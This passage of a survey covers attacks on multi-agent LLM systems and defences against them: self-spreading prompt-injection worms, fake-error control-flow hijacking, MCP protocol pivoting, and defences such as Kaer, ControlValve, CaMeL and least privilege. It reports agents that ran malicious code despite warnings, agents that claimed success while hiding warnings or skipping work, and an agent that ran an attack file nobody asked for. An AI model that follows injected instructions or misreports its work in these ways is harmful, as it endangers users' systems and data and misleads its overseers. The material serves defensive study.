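Gu and colleagues call an agent infected only if it both carries the image and misbehaves. If a carrier misbehaves with probability $\alpha$ in a given round, the infected share is $p = \alpha c$, so the equation above for $c$ also holds for $p$ only if $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.8, 75% of the agents in our example would carry the image, but only 60% would misbehave at a time. In some of the paper's failed attacks, the image kept spreading while fewer and fewer of its carriers misbehaved, so counting only harmful outputs would have missed many of the carriers.

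### The simulations behind the model

Gu and colleagues ran their main simulations on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that handles text and images, and optimised the image against that same model. Among 256 agents in fairly varied conversations, over 80% misbehaved in the sixteenth round and about 98% in the twenty-fourth. Limiting each album to two images instead of ten cut the sixteenth-round share to between 44% and 56%. This fits the model of how the image spreads, because agents with small albums lose the image sooner. Written instructions infected no agents in this set-up.

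They also simulated a million agents and infected almost all of them within 32 rounds. To save computation, they started by putting the image into 1,024 albums, although one of the paper's captions describes a single, randomly chosen starting agent. Nobody ran the simulation from one agent, but by the paper's own equation it would have taken at least 14 more rounds, which is still fast.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in a system like the team of four:

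- Agents don't meet at random. The web reader and the mailer never message each other, and almost everything goes through the orchestrator.
- Agents are not identical. Gu and colleagues did infect almost all of a population split between two models, but they had optimised the image against both. An attacker who didn't know which models the agents used would lack that advantage.
- $\beta$ and $\gamma$ need not stay constant. An agent that has received a warning may be harder to infect the second time.
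- The equation describes averages over a large population. In a team of four, an infection can easily die out or take over by luck.

The model also has no notebook. Suppose each clean agent has a chance $\nu$ per round of picking up the infection from a poisoned entry. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c + \nu(1-c).$$

When no agent is infected, the right side equals $\nu$, which is positive, so the infection starts again and there is no longer a threshold. Even if agents never infect each other ($\beta = 0$), the infected share settles at $\nu/(\nu+\gamma)$. With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a third of the agents are infected at any time until someone cleans the notebook.

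### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) soon showed that text could also spread misbehaviour from agent to agent, which only an image had done in Gu and colleagues' simulations. An email, PDF or web page contained an instruction telling each agent to carry out a harmful task and pass the instruction on. One agent read the document, and the others worked on its output in turn. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

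Self-copying helped most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that setting, the attack rarely got past the second agent unless the instruction copied itself, and even then its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw everything. But when every agent saw the full conversation and the goal was to steal data, which required several agents to cooperate, an instruction that didn't copy itself did slightly better in longer chains. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the instruction as well gave the agents too much to do at once.

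GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted infection more often than GPT-4o, but mostly because it was less capable of following instructions, including malicious ones. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the malicious instruction, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often garbled it, done nothing or made an error.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. As the equation predicts, the infection spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as clean agents ran out. It reached every agent after about 5 turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest.

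This depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, based partly on how important a model had rated them. Normally GPT-4o rated the hostile text about 2 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. A version of the text that influenced the rating got 10 out of 10 and spread throughout the town. The same agents could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how they chose which memories to recall.

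The researchers added the sender's name to each message so that agents could distinguish other agents' messages from the user's. This alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%, but combining it with special marks on agents' text stopped every attack. The marks alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attacks succeeded once the researchers designed them to get around the marks. They expect automatically generated attacks to be harder to stop than their handwritten ones.

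### Worms in agents that keep files

The agents in these early simulations had short memories and little power to act. Many assistants now save files, reread them each time they start, and run commands. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked one such assistant, OpenClaw, on a private network. They counted an agent as infected only if it saved the hostile text in its own settings, acted on it after a restart, and passed it on to other agents.

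Over 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. It worked best (82%) when an infected agent recommended a malicious skill to others. The infection travelled up to five steps from agent to agent, and it faded mainly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. Attackers can largely avoid this problem by putting the text in a skill or a web page, because every new victim fetches the same original.

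The five models differed widely in how well they resisted, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. We also can't compare 63% with the rates from 2024, because the agents, tasks and definitions of success all changed. But the attack worked on unmodified software from March 2026, and an adapted version did about as well on a second, independently developed assistant.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, explain why saved files matter so much. In their account, a persistent infection needs three events in order:

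$$W \prec R \prec A.$$

An agent writes hostile text to a file ($W$), an agent later reads it ($R$), and that agent then takes a risky action ($A$). The damage begins when an agent with the power to act reads the file, although we usually worry about who can change it. In the team of four, a hostile entry in the notebook is harmless until the coder, which can run programs, opens the notebook.

Zha and Wang spread an infection over three steps between agents built on different software. They also built a program that searches for wording likely to survive summarising, so the fading that Zhang and colleagues saw may not hold back a determined attacker. They report compliance rates only as "high" or "lower", depending on where the text entered the prompt, so we can't estimate from their results how fast such an infection would grow.

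In their proposed defence, the software labels text from outsiders, restricts how agents read it back, and removes an agent's riskier powers after it has read such text. They prove that no infection can persist through files under this defence, provided that the labels survive and the software enforces the rules. The proof does not cover false beliefs that agents restate without a label.

### Network shape

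The shape of the network matters because an infection can fail to spread at each link. If each link passes it on with probability $q$, it travels $k$ links along one route with probability $q^k$. With an illustrative value of $q = 0.63$, an infection gets from one end of a six-agent chain to the other (five links) about 10% of the time. If the same agents form a star, with one agent in the middle connected to all the others, any two outer agents are two links apart, and the infection gets from one to the other about 40% of the time.

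NetSafe, a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, examined how network shape affects security. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, cite it as part of the evidence that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect for their blocking attack, attacking a randomly chosen agent first and averaging the results over four models.

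| Shape | Agents blocked | Turns until the peak | Agents blocked by the plain order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 95% | 4.0 | 75% |
| Cycle | 91% | 4.9 | 52% |
| Chain | 83% | 6.0 | 44% |
| Tree | 80% | 5.8 | 45% |
| Random | 72% | 6.1 | 42% |

The star network was the most vulnerable to both attacks, as the simple calculation suggests. It doesn't explain why random networks did better than chains. Perhaps some random networks left a few agents poorly connected, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

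The BAD-ACTS results suggested the opposite, although the teams differed in their tasks as well as their structures. A central agent can spread an infection to every other agent if it repeats what it receives, or protect them all if it recognises the attack. In a star structure, the defender therefore has one obvious place to put a filter, at the central agent.

The company's four agents exchange messages in a star, with the orchestrator in the middle, but they can also all read and write the notebook. Text can therefore go from the web reader to the mailer without passing through the orchestrator. A filter on the orchestrator's messages would miss it, as would a monitor that tracked infected agents only through their messages. Yang and colleagues warn that changing an architecture often alters both message routes and shared memory, so experiments should vary one at a time where possible.

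### The simulated laboratory

Breaking links between agents limits infection but also hinders their work. Making the agents more suspicious has a similar drawback, which Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (AAAI 2025).

Researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents that exchanged messages and could run code. One agent managed the project, another controlled a robot, and the remaining five had other research roles. After the team had processed two messages of its normal project, the researchers sent one of those five a hostile instruction meant to get the team to make the robot cause an explosion.

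The researchers compared four defences, which they gave to every agent:

- Passive instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- A passive "vaccine" planted a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- An active vaccine planted a memory in which the agent had refused and also warned the others.

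The planted memories described other kinds of attack, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. For each of five OpenAI models, the researchers ran 36 simulations with no defence and 36 with each defence. Each set of 36 used twelve hostile instructions, three times each.

A second experiment measured cooperation by counting how often agents agreed to unusual but harmless requests. The researchers gave six such requests to each of 30 agents with ordinary message histories, under every combination of model and defence. The table shows the averages they report and the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the newer of the two versions they tested.

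| Defence | No explosion, average | Harmless requests accepted, average | No explosion, newer GPT-4o | Harmless requests accepted, newer GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

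(The cooperation averages don't quite match the five models listed individually. The paper says that this experiment used six, so the averages may include one more.)

The safety instructions prevented about half of the explosions, but made agents refuse many harmless requests. The planted memories protected the laboratory about as well on average and barely reduced cooperation. In one run with active vaccines, the first agent obeyed the hostile instruction, but its message made the others suspicious and they warned each other. In the undefended runs, the infections were hard to trace because agents mostly passed on new versions of the hostile instruction instead of exact copies.

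No defence worked for every model. The passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o-mini, which caused an explosion in half the runs with or without it. Both kinds of instruction made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. The differences between the better defences are too small to rank them, and even a defence with no explosions in 36 runs could still have a true explosion rate of about 8%.

The measure of cooperation is narrow. An agent that asks a sensible question before agreeing to an odd request may work better with others than one that agrees immediately. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring what the whole system achieves. They also used simple attacks, so an attacker who knew about the planted memories might do better.

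### Is the loss of cooperation inevitable?

With the newer GPT-4o, instructions and a passive vaccine both prevented every explosion, but only the instructions made the model refuse most harmless requests. Much of the lost cooperation must therefore have come from the instructions' crude wording. A general warning doesn't specify what an agent should be suspicious of, but an example might.

Some of the loss seems unavoidable, though. Suppose the mailer gets two requests to send the parcel costs to a new auditor, one genuine and one from an attacker, and sees the same information in both. A rule that refuses 90% of the false requests will also refuse 90% of the genuine ones. Better wording or a planted memory can't change that. The mailer needs either more information, such as confirmation from the employee, or limits that make a wrong decision less harmful.

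Limits built into the software can be very effective against attacks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a team of six agents and found that four architectural defences cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. This result is better evidence about safety than about cooperation, because a system that blocked all messages would have an even lower rate. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL, which enforces strict software rules, stopped every forgery but also most ordinary tasks.

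In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely. None of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that could break the cycle of infection. They don't establish why, but one plausible reason is that people install such an assistant to act on their files and accounts, and a sandbox restricts this.

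## How an attacker uses the authority of a trusted agent

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm by taking powers away from the agents, but agents need some powers to be useful. The coder has to run programs, and the mailer has to send email from the company's account. An attacker who can't do these things directly may still get them done by persuading an agent that can.

### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*. The deputy was a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a machine can run. Many customers shared the computer it ran on. The operator let the compiler write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission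 to change that file, even though the customer didn't.

Nobody had tampered with the compiler. When it opened the file, the operating system checked only that the compiler was allowed to write there, not whose request it was carrying out. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate powers gets it to use them on their behalf.

A language-model agent is probably easier to confuse than a compiler, because anyone whose text the agent reads can try to persuade it, while Hardy's customer could supply only a file name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security as saying that "the agent already has the permissions it needs."

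### From a web page to a running program

Suppose an employee again asks the team of four which courier would have been cheapest. An attacker has altered one courier's page to show a fake error message instead of the price list. According to the message, the rates are available only through a calculator program, which the page supplies.

The web reader can't run programs, so it saves the calculator in the notebook and reports that it is needed to get this courier's rates. Because one of its own agents has reported an obstacle and suggested a way around it, the orchestrator revises the plan and tells the coder to run the calculator. When the coder runs it, the program displays plausible rates and sends a copy of the project folder to the attacker.

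| Step | Permission that the agent used | What the next agent can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The web reader reports that the rates require the calculator | Reading public pages and reporting on them | The claim is the page's own, and the web reader hasn't checked it |
| The orchestrator tells the coder to run the calculator | Assigning work | The idea came from a web page |
| The coder runs the calculator | Running programs on the company's computer | |

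The agent that reads strangers' pages can't run programs, but its report gave the attacker a way to reach an agent that can. The company might have thought that dividing the work this way made the team safer.

### Permission at every step

Someone defending the system could argue as follows:

1. The employee may give the orchestrator tasks.
2. The orchestrator may give the coder work.
3. The coder may run programs.
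4. Therefore, the coder had permission to run the calculator.

The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Each permission exists to serve the employee's purpose, and the calculator served someone else's. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that an execution can be invalid even when every handoff in it is valid, because a summary or delegation drops the origin, purpose or scope of the request. Here the web reader dropped the origin when it presented the page's claim as its own finding, and the purpose changed when "find the rates" became "run this program".

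The missing check is easy to write down. Let $\mathrm{May}(s)$ be the set of actions that source $s$ has the right to bring about, and let $L(x)$ be the set of sources that influenced the decision to take action $x$. A check on the last handoff asks only whether

$$x \in \mathrm{May}(\text{orchestrator}).$$

A check on the whole chain asks whether every source had the right to bring the action about:

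$$x \in \bigcap_{s \in L(x)} \mathrm{May}(s).$$

The courier's page is in $L(x)$, and nobody authorized it to run programs on the company's computer, so the action fails the second check.

The coder arguably had permission, because an employee who says "get me the answer" might reasonably expect the orchestrator to decide which programs are necessary, and it did decide. But if delegating judgment in this way counts as permission, any text that persuades the orchestrator acquires the employee's authority, and the company can no longer assume that an authorised action is safe.

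The second check is also too strict to use as it stands. It would block the final email, because the couriers' pages influence its totals and no courier has the right to send email from the company's account. A usable rule has to distinguish between kinds of influence, so that a page may supply a rate but not choose which program to run. That requires a record of origin that lasts through several handoffs. Yang and colleagues describe proposals for one, including Agentic JWT, which ties each authorisation to the user's intent and the current workflow. They consider preserving intent and scope an open problem when agents reword the request on the way.

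### Control-flow hijacking

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this kind of attack control-flow hijacking. The control flow of a multi-agent system is the order in which its agents act and the task each one is given. Orchestrators adjust it in response to error messages, so a fake error message can redirect the work.

The experiments covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and included three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page designed to make it download a file and run the code inside. Each figure below is the share of 60 runs in which the system ran code that would give the attacker control of the computer. The 60 runs consisted of ten for each combination of three fake error messages and two wordings of the user's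 request.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen with the Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen with a simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen with fixed turns | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

(The paper summarises these results as averages of 45% to 64%, but the rows actually average 49% to 77%. Its AutoGen averages for web pages match the individual results for local files, and the other way round, so two columns have probably changed places.)

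When the user openly asked for the same malicious code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Its training to refuse dangerous requests evidently worked when a user asked directly, but gave little protection when the request came as a step in another agent's plan. The Gemini models never refused the user, and ran the code about 40% of the time.

Three older prompt injections had success rates of 0% or 1% in the same systems. Triedman and colleagues conclude that hijacking is a different kind of attack, though by the usual definition it is still indirect prompt injection. The comparison shows that an instruction disguised as an error report can succeed where a plain command fails, so a low success rate for familiar injections is weak evidence that a team of agents is safe.

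The attack also worked, though less often, when the page contained only a screenshot with no machine-readable text. AutoGen ran the code in 27% to 36% of those runs, depending on how it chose the next agent. Attempts to steal data succeeded less often than attempts to run code, probably because theft took more steps. With GPT-4o in every role on Crew AI, a web page caused the system to steal data in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for running the code.

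In some runs, an agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway:

- In one Crew AI run, the system reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and resolved to read it safely. It tried out its method on a dummy file, saw that the dummy wasn't what the user wanted, and went back and executed the real one.
- In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment saying that it was dangerous and should not be executed. The component that runs code executed it.
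- In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but told the orchestrator that it had succeeded. The orchestrator, which didn't get the warnings, ordered it to run the code.

A refusal protects a team only if the other agents treat it as a reason to stop, and an orchestrator whose job is to get around obstacles may try to get around the refusal too. The paper describes these runs without counting them, so we don't know how common they are, and the models date from 2024. In another run, where nothing in the user's task was an attack, a system correctly described a harmless file, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

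### The corporate findings of October 2026

In October 2026, news outlets reported similar weaknesses in the systems of companies and governments. Over five months, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin tested agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities.

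Mohiuddin's attacks start with a minor agent, such as a translation agent. These minor agents often have weak filters or none. The agent passes a hostile instruction as an ordinary task to the next agent, which carries it out because it trusts the sender. Developpez reports that the MCP servers stored each agent's credentials and that the agents trusted any other internal agent by default. Each protocol secured its own entry point, but nothing monitored what passed between protocols.

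Some of the attacks ended in server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an internal address that outsiders can't reach. The server is another confused deputy, because the attacker uses its position inside the network. Infobae reports a severity score of 8 out of 10 for a case in a Google tool that connects agents to databases, and 2.7 for one in a Rapid7 tool. It also notes that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

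Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reports that Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec regards it as a kind of prompt injection. The attack does begin that way, and Mohiuddin's term describes what it does next. Google's fix is more useful to a defender than the name. Its tool had followed redirects without properly checking where they led, so Google limited it to permitted address ranges. This limit works whether or not anyone recognises the hostile instruction.

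One researcher ran these demonstrations, and the press accounts don't include success rates, so the demonstrations can't be compared with the laboratory results. They do show that internal trust of this kind exists outside research prototypes.

### Least privilege

Google's fix follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each component only the powers that its current job requires. The coder, for example, should not be able to install software while it adds up parcel costs, even if it may need to do so for another job next week.

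Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, describe a system that applies this principle to every step of a plan. Each subtask names one agent, its instruction, the earlier outputs it may see and the capabilities it may use. Let $K_j$ be the capabilities for subtask $j$, $K_{\text{agent}}$ everything its agent can offer, and $K_{\text{task}}$ everything the user has approved for the whole task. The orchestrator accepts a plan only if, for every subtask,

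$$K_j \subseteq K_{\text{agent}} \cap K_{\text{task}}.$$

The outputs must also go only to agents the company allows to receive them. Each tool call passes through a gateway, which is ordinary software that forwards the call only if it comes from the agent whose turn it is and the tool belongs to $K_j$.

Suppose the four-agent team worked this way. For the courier task, the employee approves visiting web pages, reading the project folder, using the company's own calculation tool, looking up addresses and sending email. Two of the coder's actions then fare differently:

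- **The coder opens the list of parcels.** It is the coder's turn, the coder can read the project folder, the employee has approved that for this task, and the plan includes it in this subtask. The gateway forwards the call.
- **The coder tries to run the courier's calculator.** It is still the coder's turn, and the coder can run outside programs in other tasks. But the employee has not approved that for this one, so the plan can't include it. The gateway blocks the call, however convincing the orchestrator found the web reader's report.

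The orchestrator could propose a new plan that lets the coder run outside programs, but the software would then have to ask the employee to approve it. The employee might notice something odd, though people often approve requests that look routine.

The result depends on how narrowly the company defines each capability. In the original example, the coder wrote and ran its own program to work out the totals. If the employee had approved "running programs" in general, the gateway would have let the calculator through, because it doesn't inspect what an agent passes to a permitted tool. Narrower capabilities are safer, but someone has to define them all, and employees have to understand what they are approving.

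### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Even when agents' tools are limited, a web page can still determine which agent acts next. ControlValve prevents this by fixing the permitted sequences of agents before any of them reads untrusted material. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 hijacking paper, presents ControlValve.

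As Mallick and colleagues describe it, ControlValve derives two sets of rules from the user's request, and every call to an agent must satisfy both. The first set, called a grammar, specifies which agents may follow which. For the courier task, it might allow the web reader, then the coder, then the mailer. The second set, written by a language model, limits the instructions each agent may receive. The instruction to run the calculator fits the allowed sequence, since the coder comes after the web reader, so only the second set could block it.

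However, many tasks can't follow a plan made in advance. If one courier publishes its rates only in a scanned document, the team may need an agent that nobody expected to use. The company could permit every agent that might be needed, but such a loose grammar would stop few attacks. It could also write a new grammar whenever the team got stuck, but the new grammar would depend on the agents' latest reports, which contain the attacker's text.

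Kaer, a third approach, starts with a small plan and lets the planner revise it when a subtask fails, but the planner never reads what the failed agent wrote. The agent has to choose from twelve fixed reasons for the failure, such as a missing input or a site that refused access. The planner then picks from seven kinds of repair, such as trying again or giving the job to another agent, and the revised plan has to pass the same checks as the first. In the courier example, the web reader could report only that it hadn't found the rates, so it couldn't mention a calculator.

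Limiting agents to a fixed list of 12 failure reasons restricts how much an attacker can communicate. An agent may report several reasons at once, so each failure report can contain any of $2^{12} - 1$ combinations, or just under 12 bits of information. A single sentence of English can contain far more, including a command.

### Kaer against Magentic-One and ControlValve

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark called Cintra to compare the systems. Each of its 14 tasks contains an obstacle that the user's request doesn't mention, such as a broken document reader or a figure that appears only on a web page. They replaced the file-reading agent with a malicious one that pursued 14 hostile goals, including running a planted script, dropping a database collection and ending the task early. They ran 70 ordinary trials and 820 attacks for each system and model.

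The threat model differs from that of the 2025 hijacking paper, where all the agents were honest and the attacker controlled only a file or page. An orchestrator can hardly tell the two situations apart, because in both, a trusted agent gives it a misleading report.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks stopped | GPT-5.6 Terra: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks stopped | DeepSeek V4 Pro: tasks completed | DeepSeek V4 Pro: attacks stopped |
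|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4% | 35.0% | 78.6% | 47.8% | 84.3% | 50.1% |
| ControlValve, grammar only | 75.7% | 42.2% | 68.6% | 59.1% | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 34.3% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Kaer, failure reports in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 76.3% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% | 41.4% | 79.9% |

Undefended teams remain vulnerable even with better models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, Magentic-One still ran the planted scripts in more than 80% of the relevant trials.

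The more secure systems completed fewer tasks. Out of 70 ordinary trials with the same model, Magentic-One completed 64, Kaer 45 and ControlValve 38. Kaer solved the same eight of the 14 tasks with both GPT models and made little progress on the other six. Most of those six required the planner to learn something during the task, such as where a missing figure was, and none of the twelve reasons can be used to give a location.

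This drawback is probably smaller in everyday use than on Cintra, where every task has a hidden obstacle. That puts any system that plans ahead at a disadvantage, and ControlValve in particular should do better when the first plan works. The same people designed Kaer and Cintra. They discuss an attacker who knows every failure reason and the repairs it suggests, but report no results for one.

Kaer and ControlValve failed in different ways. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ControlValve stopped nearly all the attacks that ran scripts or changed databases, because it checks each instruction against its rules before an agent receives it. It doesn't check for steps that the orchestrator leaves out. Against ControlValve, the malicious agent got another agent that the task needed dropped from the plan in 80% of trials, and ended the task early in 59%. Neither attack worked against Kaer with that model.

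The two versions of Kaer give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the format of their failure reports. Fixed reasons cut successful attacks from 199 to 63 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 194 to 98 with Terra. Their effect on ordinary work is less clear. The share of completed tasks fell by ten percentage points with Sol and rose by almost six with Terra, but with 70 trials each, differences of that size could be partly due to chance.

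In most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer, the malicious agent claimed success instead of reporting a failure, and put its instruction in the output, which went directly to the next agent. That agent was often allowed to do what the attacker wanted, so the gateway had no basis for blocking the action. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed such instructions most readily, and the script attacks succeeded in more than half of their trials with it.

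Mallick and colleagues then added a language model that checks each output against the instruction and can reject it, giving only the fixed reasons. When the malicious agent always claimed success, the check raised the share of attacks stopped from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT models, without clearly reducing the number of completed tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the check also caught honest mistakes, and Kaer completed 38 of the 70 tasks instead of 29.

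### Information-flow rules

Kaer controls what reaches the planner, but passes each agent's whole output to the next. Information-flow control is more fine-grained, because it tracks the source of each value, as the notebook labels would, and restricts where that value may go.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind for language-model agents. One model writes a program for the task from the user's request alone, before the system reads anything untrusted. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts values from emails and web pages. As the program runs, the software tracks the sources of every value and checks a policy before each tool call.

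In the courier task, the program might get three rates, calculate three totals, look up the colleague, and send the totals. The program is already written when the second model reads the altered page, so the page can't add a step, but it can still change a value. If the policy forbids outside pages from supplying an email's recipient, the software sends the message when the recipient came from the address book and blocks it when the recipient came from the courier's page.

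Choi and colleagues' tests of CaMeL showed that strict rules of this kind can reduce an agent's usefulness even more than Kaer does. This may be partly because labels accumulate. As more results inherit a page's label, the rules forbid more actions.

Later systems try to recover some of the lost usefulness by accepting untrusted values that are too simple to do much harm. Mallick and colleagues cite FIDES, which accepts outputs that can carry little information, and work by Jacob and colleagues that lets only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list reach the privileged parts of the system. Kaer's fixed reasons apply the same idea to failure reports. If the coder got only three numbers from the web reader, instructions on the page to run something could no longer reach it.

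All this assumes that information travels only by routes the software can monitor. Yang and colleagues note that the guarantees are weaker when agents reword information, use hidden channels or cause side effects that the software doesn't mediate. A more basic limitation is that no mainstream software for running agents has adopted CaMeL, according to *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 SC Media article for security practitioners.

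### The Agents Rule of Two

SC Media describes a simpler rule that companies can apply without special software. Under the Agents Rule of Two, an agent should do at most two of the following:

- process untrusted inputs
- access sensitive systems
- change things outside itself

The rule limits what an attacker can do after gaining control of the model and does not try to recognise attacks. There is some reason to plan for an attacker who may gain control. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, cited by SC Media, human attackers got past all twelve of the prompt injection defences tested.

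The mailer in the four-agent team clearly breaks the rule because it reads email from strangers, has access to the address book and the company's mailbox, and sends messages. The company could split it into two agents, one that reads incoming mail and another that sends messages but never sees what strangers wrote.

The coder is a less obvious case. It reads private files and runs programs, which gives it two of the properties. It also processes untrusted input, because although it never opens a web page, it reads the notebook where the web reader stores text from web pages. A company that checked each agent's tools separately would approve the coder and miss the calculator attack. In a team, "untrusted inputs" has to include any source that outsiders' text can reach through other agents, and by that standard nearly every agent in this team has them.

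Applying the rule this broadly could leave the team unable to do its job. The practitioner writing in SC Media reports seeing pilot programmes fail because the restrictions had made the agents useless. The company could reduce this conflict by limiting what agents pass to each other, for instance by letting the coder read the rates from the notebook only as numbers.

### False facts in permitted actions

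Suppose the employee approves a short list of capabilities, the software fixes the plan in advance, and the coder gets only numbers. The attacker changes the courier's page to show a rate of €4.10 per parcel instead of €5.10.

The web reader reports 4.10. The coder multiplies this rate by the number of parcels, and the mailer tells the colleague in accounts that this courier is the cheapest. None of this breaks a rule. The employee approved every action, the agents acted in the planned order, and the labels correctly record that the rate came from the courier's page, which is where it is supposed to come from.

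Information-flow rules can still stop some false facts by blocking outsiders' values where the policy doesn't allow them. Agent data injection makes a stranger's text look like it came from a trusted sender. This attack fails if the software keeps track of the text's true source and the policy forbids using text from that source. The rules don't stop the false rate, because the policy allows values from its true source.

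Kaer does not guarantee correct outputs because, Mallick and colleagues argue, open-ended tasks often have no known right answer to check against. This leaves it vulnerable to an agent that skips its work. When the malicious file-reading agent did this and reported "Done", the attack succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol, more than any other attack. It never succeeded against Magentic-One with that model, because Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply and noticed the missing work. Reading the replies also exposed Magentic-One to hostile instructions.

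The added output check almost eliminated such silent failures, since an empty answer doesn't satisfy the instruction. But the check would miss an incorrect rate of €4.10, because that answer does satisfy the instruction. To find that error, the company needs another source for the rate, such as the courier's last invoice. It could also limit the harm from a wrong rate, for example by having a person confirm the price with the courier before the company signs a contract.

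## How malicious agents sway a group decision

A company that doubts a single report of a courier's rate can ask several agents for the rate and combine their answers. An attacker who controls one of those agents then has to sway the whole group. Whether the attacker can do this depends on how many agents they control and how the group decides.

### Three generals and one traitor

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved a limit on how many computers in a group can fail or send false information if the rest are still to reach agreement. Two years later, they illustrated the problem with a story about Byzantine generals.

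Suppose a commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to two lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other which order he received. One of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

The first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant claims to have received "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

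- The second lieutenant is a traitor and is lying about his order. The commander is loyal, so the first lieutenant must attack.
- The commander is a traitor who sent the lieutenants different orders, and the second lieutenant is telling the truth.

The first lieutenant sees the same messages whether the traitor is the commander or the other lieutenant, so he has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant has received "retreat" and hears that his colleague received "attack", so by the same reasoning he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things. Sending more messages doesn't help, because the traitor can keep up the deception.

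Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority among his own order and the two reported to him. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the commander's order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends two "attack" orders and one "retreat", the lieutenants all report honestly, so all three count two orders to attack and follow them.

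In general, $n$ generals can tolerate $f$ traitors only if

$$n > 3f,$$

so two traitors require at least seven generals. A larger army in which a third of the generals are traitors fails for the same reason as the group of three. Divide it into three equal camps, put all the traitors in one camp, and the camps are in the position of the three generals.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. A traitorous lieutenant can no longer falsely claim that the commander ordered a retreat, because he can't produce a signed order. A traitorous commander can still sign two different orders, but the lieutenants will discover this when they compare orders, and can both fall back on a prearranged choice. With these signatures, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, provided that messages arrive and the generals notice when one is missing.

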